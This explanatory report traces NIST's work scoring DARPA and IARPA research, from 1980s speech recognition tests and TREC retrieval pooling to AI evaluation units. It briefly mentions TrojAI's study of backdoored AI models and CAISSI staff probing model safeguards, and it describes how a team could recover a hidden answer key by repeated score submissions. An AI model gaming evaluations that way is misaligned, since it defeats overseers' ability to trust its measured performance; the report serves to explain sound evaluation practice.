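# NIST as independent evaluator for DARPA and IARPA research programmes

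## What do NIST, DARPA and IARPA do, and what is an independent evaluator?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the measurement agency of the United States government. Much of its work concerns physical things such as time signals, reference materials and the calibration of instruments. Since the 1980s, a small group of its staff has also designed tests for research that other agencies pay for, withheld the answers from the research teams, and scored the teams' results. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was the first of these agencies, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) came later.

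NIST's evaluation work began with speech recognition and spread to text retrieval and other fields. A recent example is TrojAI, an IARPA programme on finding backdoors in AI models, which are behaviours that someone has hidden in a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The same arrangement might suit newer programmes on AI interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and robustness (whether a model still works properly on strange or hostile input), such as DARPA's AI Forge.

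### The three agencies

The Commerce Department's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page gives NIST's mission as promoting innovation and industrial competitiveness "by advancing measurement science, standards, and technology". NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market. It can publish a test method or a security guideline, which a legislature or a buyer may then write into a law or a contract. It has influence because it is technically competent and has no competing product. In a 2026 presentation of the agency's AI work, Schlenoff claimed that NIST has "a key role as neutral convener" of organisations that disagree about AI.

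DARPA is part of the Defense Department and was founded in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It has no laboratories of its own and pays universities, companies and other laboratories for research that the armed services would probably find too risky or too long-term to fund themselves. IARPA follows the same model for the intelligence agencies. It runs no operations and deploys no equipment. *Organization*, a 2013 IARPA page, describes the intelligence agencies as IARPA's customers and the expected recipients of its results.

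### How an ARPA-style programme runs

DARPA was originally called ARPA, and the kind of research programme that DARPA and IARPA run is still called "ARPA-style". Such a programme has a technical goal and a time limit, and its programme manager funds several competing teams and can drop them.

The programme manager is usually a scientist or engineer on a limited term. IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* lists the duties as choosing the goals, developing "rigorous test and evaluation criteria", setting short-term and long-term milestones, and handling procurement and money. A typical IARPA programme lasts three to five years, so a manager may leave after completing one programme.

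Once the goal is fixed, the agency publishes a solicitation, a public document that describes the problem and invites proposals. IARPA's (2020) solicitation for BRIAR, a programme on recognising people from a distance, set out the technical challenges, divided the work into three phases and listed the expertise a team would need. Universities, companies and laboratories apply, and the agency picks several of them, called performers, often because they propose different methods. Each phase has targets, normally numerical, and at the end the manager compares the results with them and decides which performers continue.

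How hard to make the targets is a matter of judgement. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, described his funding reviews as "milestone-driven" and thought his success rate was too high. About 70 per cent of the work was passing successfully to the agencies, and he wanted 50 per cent because a higher rate meant that IARPA was picking problems that were too easy. Research that misses its targets can still be useful. Rob Rahmer, who has been a programme manager at IARPA, explained in IARPA's *Disbelief to Doubt* that an intelligence agency may gladly take a technology from a programme that failed to meet its metrics if it is perhaps ten times better than the one the agency has.

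### The evaluator's four jobs

The test and evaluation (T&E) team, which is separate from the performers, builds the tests and scores the results. The fullest account of its daily work is Michael Maxwell's *The Role of Test and Evaluation in Social and Behavioral Sciences*. Maxwell worked at a University of Maryland language research centre that served on the T&E teams of three IARPA programmes. He wrote that the scores matter a great deal to everyone involved, because a sponsor may drop performers over them and even the programme's survival can depend on them.

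A T&E team can hold four jobs. The first is defining the task, which means deciding what a system must do, on what material, and what counts as success. IARPA's Babel programme, which developed search technology for recorded speech, sought methods that would work in almost any language but could test only a sample. Maxwell's centre advised on a list of 26 languages, of which the programme used 25. They included tonal and non-tonal languages, simple and complex grammars, and different scripts. If the list had contained only close relatives of English, IARPA could have learned little from good scores about how the methods would perform on the next unfamiliar language.

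The next step is making the data, which is slow and expensive because people must collect the material, label it and check the labels. In MATERIAL, an IARPA programme on searching foreign-language documents with English queries, annotators did not agree with one another well enough at first, so the T&E team had to devise new methods. Even small choices about the data have drawbacks. For example, Pashto writers use certain letters so inconsistently that a T&E team will often merge them into one, which removes noise but also discards information that a system might have used.

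Scoring is nearly mechanical when there is a clean answer key. Mercury, a programme on predicting events such as disease outbreaks and political crises, had no such key. To mark the predictions made by the performers' systems, the T&E team had to extract an accurate record of events from the news, a process that was still being improved when Maxwell wrote.

The last job is reporting, which means deciding who sees the results, in what detail, and with how much explanation. Babel's scores varied widely between the 25 languages, and the variation had no obvious connection with the features the team had used to choose the languages. The programme had money for only a very preliminary look at the reasons. IARPA therefore knew how well the systems did in each language, but could not predict how well they would do in a new one or what that would cost.

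The four jobs can be split among organisations. The T&E teams that Maxwell knew combined NIST, one or more government laboratories and a university centre, and he recommended that every team include all three (his own centre was a university one, so he had an interest in the advice). The work was divided differently for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions for AI models that the company Scale AI released in October 2026 in partnership with the NIST unit that tests advanced AI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, experts curated the questions, and Scale ran the test on about 30 models. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, thought that the analysis and the policy decisions should stay with the government. When a test is called "independent", it therefore helps to know which of the four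 jobs the outsider held, because an evaluator who only scores has to work with the choices made by whoever defined the task.

### A common task, with an answer key

Most of the evaluations that NIST has run for DARPA and IARPA are common task evaluations, in which all teams attempt the same task on the same data and the evaluator scores them by the same metric. Suppose, for example, that a sponsor wants software that can tell whether a speaker in a short audio clip is using Pashto or Dari. The evaluator collects 100 clips, and native speakers label each one. Those labels are the ground truth, the known correct answers used for scoring. Every team's program labels the same 100 clips, and the metric is the number it gets right. Random guessing would get about 50. If one team scores 91 and another 84, the difference can't be due to harder clips or stricter scoring, but with so few clips it could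 still be luck.

If the evaluator sends out the clips without the labels, a team could still hire a Pashto speaker to listen to them. A stricter method is to sequester the test data, which means that the teams never see them and instead submit their programs for the evaluator to run.

Even sequestered data can leak through the scores. If a team may submit as often as it likes and the clips always come in the same order, it can submit a program, note the score, and then reverse the program's answer on the first clip only. The original answer was wrong if the score rises by one and right if it falls by one. After about a hundred submissions the team has the complete answer key without having heard any of the clips, and can write a program that scores 100 without recognising any language. Real teams seldom cheat so crudely, but repeatedly tuning a system against the score, even honestly, has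 a milder form of the same effect. Evaluators therefore limit submissions, and some keep a second hidden test set, called a holdout set, to check whether teams have fitted their systems to the first.

Keeping test data secret matters more with modern AI models, because developers train them on vast amounts of public text, which can include published test questions. Fenkell told FedScoop that DualChem's data is withheld because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a good score may reflect familiarity with the questions.

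### Why an outsider keeps the score

Letting performers grade themselves causes problems even when they are honest. A team that picks its own test data will tend to pick data it understands, and after trying several metrics it will tend to favour one on which it did well. Its scores will not be comparable with those of a rival that made other choices. Since the sponsor uses the scores to decide which teams to keep funding, each team also has a strong reason to settle doubtful points in its own favour. Commercial AI is an example of a field with no common examiner. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

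The sponsor also has a conflict of interest, though a weaker one. The programme manager wrote the goals, chose the teams and must defend the budget, so if every team fails, it reflects badly on the manager. Matheny said he was proud of IARPA's failures, but that may be harder for a manager in the second year of a first programme. A losing team is also more likely to accept a low score from an evaluator who did not choose its rivals.

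Good testing also needs staff who stay, and this practical reason for using an independent evaluator may have mattered as much as avoiding bias. DARPA and IARPA managers "quickly move on to other positions", as Maxwell observed, and IARPA avoids turning programmes into permanent institutions as a matter of principle. Without a permanent body to keep them, scoring software, labelled recordings and knowledge of past mistakes would be scattered at the end of each programme.

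"Independent" here primarily means separate from the performers. An independent evaluator may still depend on the sponsor. In Maxwell's account, the DARPA or IARPA programme manager led the T&E teams, and the sponsor funded them. How that affects an evaluator's neutrality is a separate question.

### Interagency agreements

The money usually moves through an interagency agreement, which sets out the work one federal agency will do for another and the price. The Economy Act of 1932 gives agencies a general power to buy services from one another. The agency that does the work uses its own staff and laboratories.

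Pallett's one-page summary from 1992, *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement*, gives two goals for NIST's work on DARPA's spoken language programme, the successor to the first speech tests. NIST was to coordinate the design, development and distribution of collections of recorded speech and text, and to design the benchmark tests, coordinate their running and analyse the results. It therefore took part in all four of the evaluator's jobs, but did not have full control of them. It planned the next round of tests "as required by the DARPA Program Manager and Coordinating Committee", and used recording software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. DARPA did not pay for everything, as one item on the list, a database of isolated words made with Texas Instruments, drew on NIST's own funds.

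### Two parts of NIST: ITL and CAISSI

Two units of NIST now test AI. They have different histories and different customers.

The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), the older of the two, ran the evaluations of speech, retrieval and TrojAI and still runs new ones. In July 2026 NIST (2026) set out the plan for one of them, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside groups contribute datasets that nobody else can access, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. One stated purpose is to "serve as a neutral 3rd party". NIST aims to cover hundreds of tasks, but AITE started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the first subjects as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Like the older evaluations, AITE uses hidden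 data and a common metric, but it has no sponsor who can drop a team.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is much younger and has had three names. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported the next day. It stayed within NIST. At an awards ceremony a week earlier, Lutnick had described it as a place to go to have a model checked and said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

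The third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers only those agencies, as The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) noted. The centre took its present name within about a month of the order, since FedScoop called it "recently renamed" on 28 October, and the name appears on an official notice of 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The change of word has no technical content, because the order defines Super Intelligence using the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

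CAISSI works mainly on commercial AI models, whose makers are not performers in a research programme, so it depends on their consent. By March 2026 it had signed memoranda with three leading AI companies, which gave it access to models before and after release and waived their terms of service so that its staff could try to break the safeguards, according to a NIST (2026) presentation to its advisory committee. Its duties include TrojAI's subject. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among them assessing adversaries' AI systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The centre is small for the duties it has. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 the head of NIST was filling in because it had no permanent head, according to ABC News'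 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

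## How did NIST come to score DARPA's speech recognition research?

DARPA put NIST in charge of its speech recognition tests in 1986. The field then had a poor reputation. A prominent engineer had dismissed it as a waste of money in 1969, and a large DARPA programme had ended in 1976 with an argument over whether it had met its targets. When DARPA resumed large-scale funding in the 1980s, it agreed the tests with the researchers beforehand and had a separate agency run them.

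### Pierce's letter

The engineer was John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. His letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* was titled "Whither speech recognition?" Its summary begins, as quoted in IEEE's *Speech Rec* (2021), "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous."

Pierce thought that people do not recognise speech from sound alone. In *Whither Speech Recognition?*, an essay named after Pierce's letter, Furui (古井, 2015) recalls Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. The native speaker guesses much of it from knowledge of the language. Pierce inferred that a general-purpose recogniser would need about as much intelligence and knowledge of English as a native speaker, which he considered a distant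 prospect.

Pierce also criticised the field's methods, which had more to do with what followed. According to Furui's summary, he held that researchers had spent much money and time without gaining any basic, clear and certain knowledge, and that their work was experience, not experiment. Each laboratory could choose its own speakers and word list, so nobody could compare the results. Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research after the letter and resumed it only several years later, under Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese company NTT.

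### The Speech Understanding Research programme

According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Lawrence Roberts, the director of DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce chaired. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included the AI pioneer Allen Newell, persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The system was also supposed to misunderstand less than a tenth of what was said. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund the programme for five more.

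At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) demonstrated two systems, Harpy and Hearsay, and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) demonstrated another. Nobody tested the system that two other contractors, SRI and the System Development Corporation, had built together. Harpy came closest to the targets and may have exceeded them, but researchers and DARPA officials quarrelled over how the tests had been handled. The programme had begun before anyone had fully worked out how to measure performance, so they had no agreed procedure for settling the argument. Some of DARPA's research managers believed the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the second five years.

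The dispute was one of several reasons the programme closed. In Norberg's (1991) *An Interview with Allen Newell*, Newell described attempts by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, to cut back AI research, and speech recognition in particular. J.C.R. Licklider, another of Roberts's advisers, thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a device good enough to show people. The National Research Council also quotes an observer who blamed the short-term goals and milestones that DARPA had imposed on a field too young for them. Better tests would have removed one argument for closing the programme, but Heilmeier would still have wanted military applications soon, and if that observer was right, the targets themselves were part of the problem.

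### A separate agency takes over the tests

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, under its Strategic Computing Program. According to the National Research Council, the earlier quarrel led DARPA managers and the researchers they funded to agree in detail from the start on the methods and criteria of evaluation.

DARPA relied on the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), as NIST was called until 1988. The arrangement began at a DARPA workshop in Palo Alto in February 1986. According to the proceedings, *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986), the programme manager, Commander Allen Sears, closed the general session by announcing that David Pallett of NBS would manage performance evaluation and data collection. Sears had told the teams to cooperate and adopt whatever components worked best, whoever had made them. Fred Jelinek, an invited reviewer from IBM, warned that researchers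 find it hard to give up their own methods for somebody else's. In the following years Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager who championed speech research, based his case for funding it mainly on regular scoring by a neutral agency.

NBS took some part in the research. Its researchers presented papers on pitch tracking and vowel sounds at the same workshop, and Sears put one of them, James Hieronymus, in charge of integrating the teams' technology. But NBS did not enter a recogniser in the tests.

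### One round of testing

In the first common task, Resource Management, a computer had to transcribe people reading scripted questions and commands about a fleet of ships. The rounds of March and October 1987, June 1988 and February 1989 followed much the same pattern. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes the June 1988 round in the most detail.

The work began with the corpus, the collection of recordings and transcripts. BBN, which was also a performer, wrote about 2,800 sentences containing 991 different words, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. Part of the corpus was for training the recognisers and another part for development tests, and Pallett held back a further part for later evaluations. In June 1988 he chose 300 sentences from unused development recordings, 25 from each of 12 speakers. He released some of the evaluation recordings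 for the two tests of 1989 and was still holding others after that.

Before the test, the researchers had to agree on training data. Some recognisers were "speaker-dependent", meaning they were trained on the voice they would be tested on, while "speaker-independent" ones had to recognise voices they had not been trained on. Eight of the 12 test speakers also appeared in the material for developing speaker-independent systems, so a system trained on all of it would have been tested on some familiar voices. At a meeting in May 1988, several DARPA researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that excluded all of the test speakers.

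NBS then sent the test recordings and its scoring software to the sites. Each site ran its recogniser twice, first allowing any word to follow any other, and then using a word-pair grammar, a list of which words could follow which, that BBN had derived from the sentences. The sites could not change anything else between runs. They scored the transcripts with the NBS software, reported each speaker's errors and the processing time, and made the raw output available to NBS for further analysis. The round ended with a meeting where the teams compared results.

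The sites had the recordings, unlike in a test on sequestered data, and ran their systems on their own computers. NBS controlled the choice of sentences and the scoring software, but had to trust the teams for the rest.

The two rounds of 1987 also included a live test, in which people visited BBN and CMU and spoke into a microphone. In March 1987, three visitors spoke 30 sentences each. The systems typically took up to 30 seconds to respond, about ten times as long as the sentence. Error rates for the visitors were similar to those for the recorded speakers, but higher than for some of the practised speakers whom sites used in their demonstrations, so a sponsor who had seen only the demonstrations would have overestimated the systems. NBS dropped the live tests in 1988 after finding that they took a great deal of effort.

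Pallett published his mistakes in selecting test sentences so that teams and sponsors could take them into account when comparing one round with the next. He had called the selection for March 1987 random, but he had mostly taken the first 25 sentences on each speaker's tape. This could have affected the scores, because people tend to read carefully at the start of a recording session and more casually later. In October he reused ten sentences per speaker on which BBN's system had made errors in March, to show progress on hard material. That made the test harder than a random sample would have, and nobody completed the planned analysis of progress.

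### Counting the errors

The main result was the word error rate. A recogniser can replace a word with a wrong one (a substitution), leave a word out (a deletion) or add a word that nobody spoke (an insertion). The rate is the total of these errors divided by the number of words in the reference, the correct transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

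Suppose a speaker says "show me the ships in the north Atlantic" and the recogniser returns "show me ships in and the fourth Atlantic".

| Reference | show | me | the | ships | in | – | the | north | Atlantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | show | me | – | ships | in | and | the | fourth | Atlantic |
| **Error** | | | deletion | | | insertion | | substitution | |

With three errors in eight reference words, the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. The recogniser got six of the eight words right, or 75 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 because the inserted word counts as an error but doesn't reduce the number of correct words. Insertions can also push a very bad system's error rate above 100 per cent.

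The count depends on how the two sentences are aligned. Comparing the words in order, first with first and second with second, would give four substitutions in this example and an error rate of 50 per cent. NIST's software therefore looked for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. Fisher and Fiscus's *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation* gives the penalties as 4 for a substitution and 3 for an insertion or a deletion. The total is 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 for the alignment in the table and 4 × 4 = 16 for the word-by-word comparison, so the software would choose the first.

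It finds the cheapest alignment without trying them all, by a method known as dynamic programming. Let C(i, j) be the lowest penalty for aligning the first i words of the reference with the first j words of the output. C(i, j) is then the smallest of these three values:

- C(i−1, j−1), plus 0 if the two latest words match and 4 if they do not
- C(i−1, j) + 3, which treats the latest reference word as deleted
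- C(i, j−1) + 3, which treats the latest output word as inserted

The program fills in a grid of these values from the start of both sentences to the end, then traces back the path with the lowest total penalty. Setting the penalty at 4 for a substitution and 3 for an insertion or deletion keeps a wrong word from counting twice. For example, "fourth" in place of "north" could be one substitution, with a penalty of 4, or a deletion followed by an insertion, with a total penalty of 6, so the software records one error. The software uses the penalties only to find the alignment, and each error counts as one in the error rate.

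### Disputes about the scoring rules

In March 1987 the teams had not yet agreed on scoring software. BBN, CMU and Texas Instruments each gave NBS their own, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory later added another, and NBS wrote a program that combined what it considered the best features. NBS also had to impose a common spelling, because systems could otherwise have lost points for correct answers. One CMU system wrote "CITRUS-1" to mark a particular pronunciation of "citrus", and BBN's system treated San Diego as two words where the official word list had one.

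From June 1988 NBS accepted a homophone (a different word with the same sound) as correct in runs without a grammar, because a recogniser could not identify the intended word from sound alone. It continued to count homophones as errors in runs with a grammar, which gave the system other clues. Pallett expected the change to improve the scores without a grammar slightly, so part of any gain since 1987 would have come from the rule rather than from better recognisers. In the official score, NBS still counted "max" for "maximum" as an error, as well as the loss of "the", which accounted for many of the best systems' errors and seldom changed the meaning.

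Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa, found a more basic weakness. The software picks the alignment with the lowest total error penalty, so it will match some words that agree only by chance, and it will count a deletion and an insertion as a single substitution wherever it can. Hunt simulated the effect with eight-word sentences and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. For a good recogniser the bias was tiny, with an estimated insertion rate of 2.46 per cent against a true rate of 2.54. For a very poor one, the software reported 0.16 per cent deletions against a true 26.9, and 73.2 per cent insertions against a true 100. With substitutions included, the total error rate comes to about 154 per cent by the software's count, against a true rate of about 181 per cent.

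Hunt's remedy was to use each word's start and end times, so that the software could not match words from different parts of a sentence. The DARPA community judged that marking those times by hand was not worth the effort, particularly since the bias was small for good systems. NIST later tried a different change, an alignment method that tends to match words with similar sounds. To find out whether it was better, Fisher and Fiscus took 25 sentences that the old and new methods aligned differently, all from a 1992 test, and asked 13 speech experts to choose between the two alignments without knowing which was which. The experts preferred the new method in 292 of 325 judgements, and each of the 13 preferred it overall. Several came from organisations whose systems NIST was scoring, and Pallett was also one of the experts, but the blind design gave them little opportunity to favour anyone.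 NIST put the new alignment method into its software the following year.

### Whether two systems really differ

One system can have a lower error rate than another by luck, especially on a few hundred sentences. From the end of the 1980s, NIST therefore added to its comparisons statistical tests that rely on every system transcribing the same speech.

One of them, McNemar's test, works with whole sentences. Suppose that systems A and B transcribe the same 300 sentences, and that A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 18. The sentences that both get right, or both get wrong, do not show which system is better. If the systems were equally good, each of the 48 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would happen about 11 per cent of the time. The usual threshold is 5 per cent, so A's lead of four percentage points would not count as a real difference.

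McNemar's test counts a sentence with one wrong word the same as a sentence with ten. NIST also used a matched-pairs test, which divides the speech into short segments, subtracts one system's errors from the other's in each, and checks whether the average difference is large compared with its variation across segments. This test makes better use of the word counts, so it can often detect smaller differences. Whether a difference is statistically significant matters as much as the ranking to a sponsor deciding which team to drop, because the results may not distinguish the first-placed system from the second.

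### Why a vocabulary of 1,000 words was not enough to define the task

Each site ran its system with and without a grammar, using the same vocabulary, and the scores were very different. In October 1987 the best results with a grammar had a word error rate of about 6.5 per cent, made up of about 2.5 per cent substitutions, 2.5 per cent insertions and 1.5 per cent deletions. The worst results without a grammar had a word error rate of over 150 per cent, including 78 per cent substitutions and 75 per cent insertions.

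The difference came from perplexity, roughly the number of words a recogniser has to choose from at each point in a sentence. The word-pair grammar reduced it to about 60, while without a grammar any of the 991 words could come next. The 1971 targets specified the vocabulary size but not how tightly a grammar could restrict the choice, so a team could meet them on a much easier task than its critics had in mind. Even in 1988, as Pallett noted, the field had no general agreement on how to describe different systems' grammars. NBS avoided the problem by requiring every site to run the same grammar.

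### Harder tasks

Resource Management was limited because speakers read prepared sentences from a small vocabulary. Pallett's 1989 progress report, *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, described a new working group whose first job was to adapt the tests to spontaneous, goal-directed speech. He also expected two more sites to join the February 1989 tests, including AT&T Bell Laboratories, which had given up speech recognition after Pierce's letter.

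The spontaneous task was the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), in which people asked for flight information in their own words and the computer had to look up the answer in an airline database. Because the system had to understand the request as well as transcribe it, NIST scored both the answers and the words. NIST collected some of the speech itself, and Pallett reported that by early 1993 it had installed ATIS systems from MIT and SRI so that people could talk to them. That January it also tried an "end-to-end" evaluation of the whole exchange between user and computer.

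For dictation, DARPA replaced Resource Management with sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. NIST ran the last Resource Management test in September 1992. The new corpus had vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words. Doug Paul of Lincoln Laboratory and Janet Baker of Dragon Systems, whose organisations both entered the tests, worked out most of the details of its design. A DARPA coordinating committee supervised the plans, and NIST contracted Texas Instruments and SRI to record much of the speech.

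NIST tried the new test out in February 1992 before using it for a full evaluation. Pallett, in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, gave the timetable. NIST sent two discs of test speech to four sites on 17 January, received 22 sets of transcripts by 17 February and returned the scores two days later, in time for a workshop the same week. Some of the scores differed slightly from those that the sites had calculated for themselves, partly because NIST's software mishandled left parentheses. The teams had had little time to develop their systems, and NIST published only the best result in each category, without naming the site. These are the results for speakers who read the punctuation marks aloud:

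| Speech | Vocabulary | Best word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known speaker, about 2,400 training sentences | 5,000 | 6.7% |
| Known speaker, 600 training sentences | 5,000 | 12.9% |
| Unknown speaker | 5,000 | 16.6% |
| Unknown speaker | 20,000 | 32.8% |
| Unknown speaker, spontaneous dictation | not fixed | 45.5% |

The best error rate of 1992 was about the same as the best of October 1987, although the vocabulary was five times as large. Error rates ranged from 6.7 to 45.5 per cent, which a single number for "speech recognition accuracy" would not have shown. They also depended on the microphone. SRI's error rate was 16.6 per cent with a good headset microphone and 26.0 per cent with other microphones that picked up more noise. Only one site attempted the spontaneous dictation, so the figure for that test is a weaker guide to what the field could do.

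The tests became harder over time as the speech and vocabulary changed, but word error rate remained the common measure. Teams without DARPA funding also wanted to take part. According to the Saras Institute, the tests opened to foreign participants in 1992, and the National Research Council names Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI among those that joined.

In the 1990s the tests moved on to speech that was not read from a prompt. The Switchboard corpus consists of telephone conversations in which people could use any words, and some recognisers tested on it had vocabularies of more than 65,000 words. Broadcast news added music, noise, interviews and many different speakers. The best systems had a word error rate of about 13.5 per cent in NIST's 1998 broadcast news test, but the best overall rate in its March 2000 telephone test was still about 25 per cent. By then NIST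 was also measuring how useful the imperfect transcripts were. Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus (2000) explain in *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* that NIST extended the broadcast news tests to finding relevant stories in recorded speech and following a topic from one report to the next.

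## How did TREC extend the method to text retrieval?

In the early 1990s DARPA started TIPSTER, a programme to find documents and extract facts from large collections of ordinary text. It paid four contractors to work on finding documents. NIST gave the same documents and questions to a much wider group of researchers, and in November 1992 about 100 people from 25 groups met to compare their results at the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), according to Harman's *Overview of TREC-1*. Donna Harman of NIST led the early conferences. Ellen Voorhees, who had entered a system in the first conference, later joined NIST and succeeded her.

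Retrieval researchers had shared test material since the 1960s, but the best-known set, the Cranfield collection, held only 1,400 documents. In *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)*, Harman wrote that research groups had never made a concerted effort to use the same data and measures, so their results did not build on one another. Pierce had said something similar about speech research. Harman also noted that nobody knew whether methods that worked on 1,400 documents would work on a collection of realistic size. The first TREC used 742,611 documents, mostly newspaper and newswire stories, computer magazines, government notices and scientific abstracts.

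### Open to anyone

TREC was open to any group from the start, whereas DARPA's speech tests began with funded teams and admitted outsiders later. Most TREC participants had no DARPA contract. Each group signed an agreement to protect the copyright of the documents, ran its system on its own computers and sent NIST the results. Groups that could not handle the full collection could use a quarter of it, and companies that wanted to keep their algorithms secret could enter for evaluation only.

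A bad score did less harm to a group than to a DARPA performer, because TREC had no programme manager who could drop the group. NIST still publishes every result under the name of the organisation that submitted it. To limit commercial misuse, NIST's 2026 *Call for Participation* bars participants from making "any advertising claims based on TREC results".

DARPA was still a co-sponsor in 1999, according to NIST's *Proceedings 1999*, and NIST has continued the conference since. The number of groups rose to 117 in 2005 and peaked at 121 in 2011. Researchers also keep using the test collections for years. Once NIST has released the documents, questions and correct answers, any researcher can score a new system without hiring people to read its output. A collection from 2019 received 32 citations in papers at just two conferences in 2024.

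### Making an answer key from the teams' own results

NIST had the correct transcript for a speech test before any team ran its recogniser. The equivalent for retrieval would be a complete list of the documents that answer each question, which nobody had.

TREC calls its questions topics. Each topic in the first TREC had a short title, a one-sentence description and a narrative that set out what made a document relevant. For the topic "Natural Language Processing", a relevant document had to identify a company or institution developing or marketing such technology, name the technology and describe at least one feature of the product. People who used retrieval systems in their work wrote these topics. Today NIST's own assessors write many of the topics and then judge the documents. Most of these assessors are retired intelligence analysts, according to *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*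 (Soboroff and Awad, 2026).

Judging every document against all 100 topics of the first TREC would have taken more than 74 million decisions. At 30 seconds each, that is about 300 years of full-time work. A random sample would not have helped much, because relevant documents are rare and the sample would have had to be enormous to catch enough of them. Harman instead used pooling, a method that Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in Britain in 1975:

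1. Each group runs its system on every topic and sends NIST a ranked list of documents.
2. For each topic, NIST takes the documents at the top of each list, usually the first 100.
3. NIST merges them and removes the duplicates. What remains is the pool.
4. NIST sorts the pool by document number, so the order does not reveal how highly any system ranked a document.
5. One assessor reads the whole pool for that topic and marks each document relevant or not.
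6. NIST scores every list against these judgements and treats all documents outside the pool as not relevant.

In 1992 the assessors read an average of 1,462 documents per topic. The systems' results overlapped surprisingly little. The 33 sets of results for new questions could have contributed up to 3,300 different documents to each pool, and they contributed about 1,279. Harman welcomed the low overlap because a wide variety of systems is more likely to find most of the relevant documents.

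Suppose three systems search 1,000 documents for one topic, each returns six documents, and NIST pools the top three from each. The table lists the document numbers, with a tick beside those the assessor marked relevant.

| Rank | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 ✓ | 12 ✓ | 95 ✓ |
| 2 | 40 | 21 ✓ | 12 ✓ |
| 3 | 7 ✓ | 64 | 21 ✓ |
| 4 | 33 | 7 ✓ | 40 |
| 5 | 58 | 80 | 58 |
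| 6 | 21 ✓ | 33 | 71 |

The top three ranks have nine entries but only six different documents: 7, 12, 21, 40, 64 and 95. The assessor reads those six and finds that 7, 12, 21 and 95 are relevant. System A ranked document 21 sixth, below the cut-off, but still gets credit for it because B and C put it into the pool.

### Average precision

The two basic measures of retrieval are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. A system can usually raise one at the expense of the other by returning a longer or shorter list. Average precision combines them by averaging the precision at the rank of each relevant document known to exist, counting zero for any the system missed.

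System A has relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 6, and it missed document 95. Its precision is 1/1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/6 at rank 6:

average precision = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 0) / 4 = 0.54

B scores 0.69 and C scores 0.75. C found no more relevant documents than the others, but it ranked all three at the top. NIST averages the scores over all topics to get the mean average precision, and each topic has equal weight, however many relevant documents it has.

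Scores also depend on the length of the lists. The first TREC asked for only 200 documents per topic and counted any relevant document ranked lower as missed. Harman scored one TIPSTER system both ways, using a related measure that averages precision at 11 levels of recall. The system scored 0.421 on its full ranking and 0.327 on its first 200 documents. All groups had the same limit, so they could still compare their scores, but Harman planned to lengthen the lists to at least 500 documents for the second conference.

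The assessor never read document 33, which A ranked fourth and B sixth. If it is relevant, there are five relevant documents, and C drops from first place to last, with new scores of 0.62 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.60 for C.

### Whether the assessor matters

People often disagree about what is relevant. To find out how much this affects the results, Voorhees had two more assessors judge a sample of the pool for each topic of the 1995 conference. Each sample had up to 200 documents that the original assessor had marked relevant and 200 that the original assessor had not. According to NIST, the experiment used 14 assessors. Any two assessors agreed on only 42 to 49 per cent of the documents that at least one of them called relevant.

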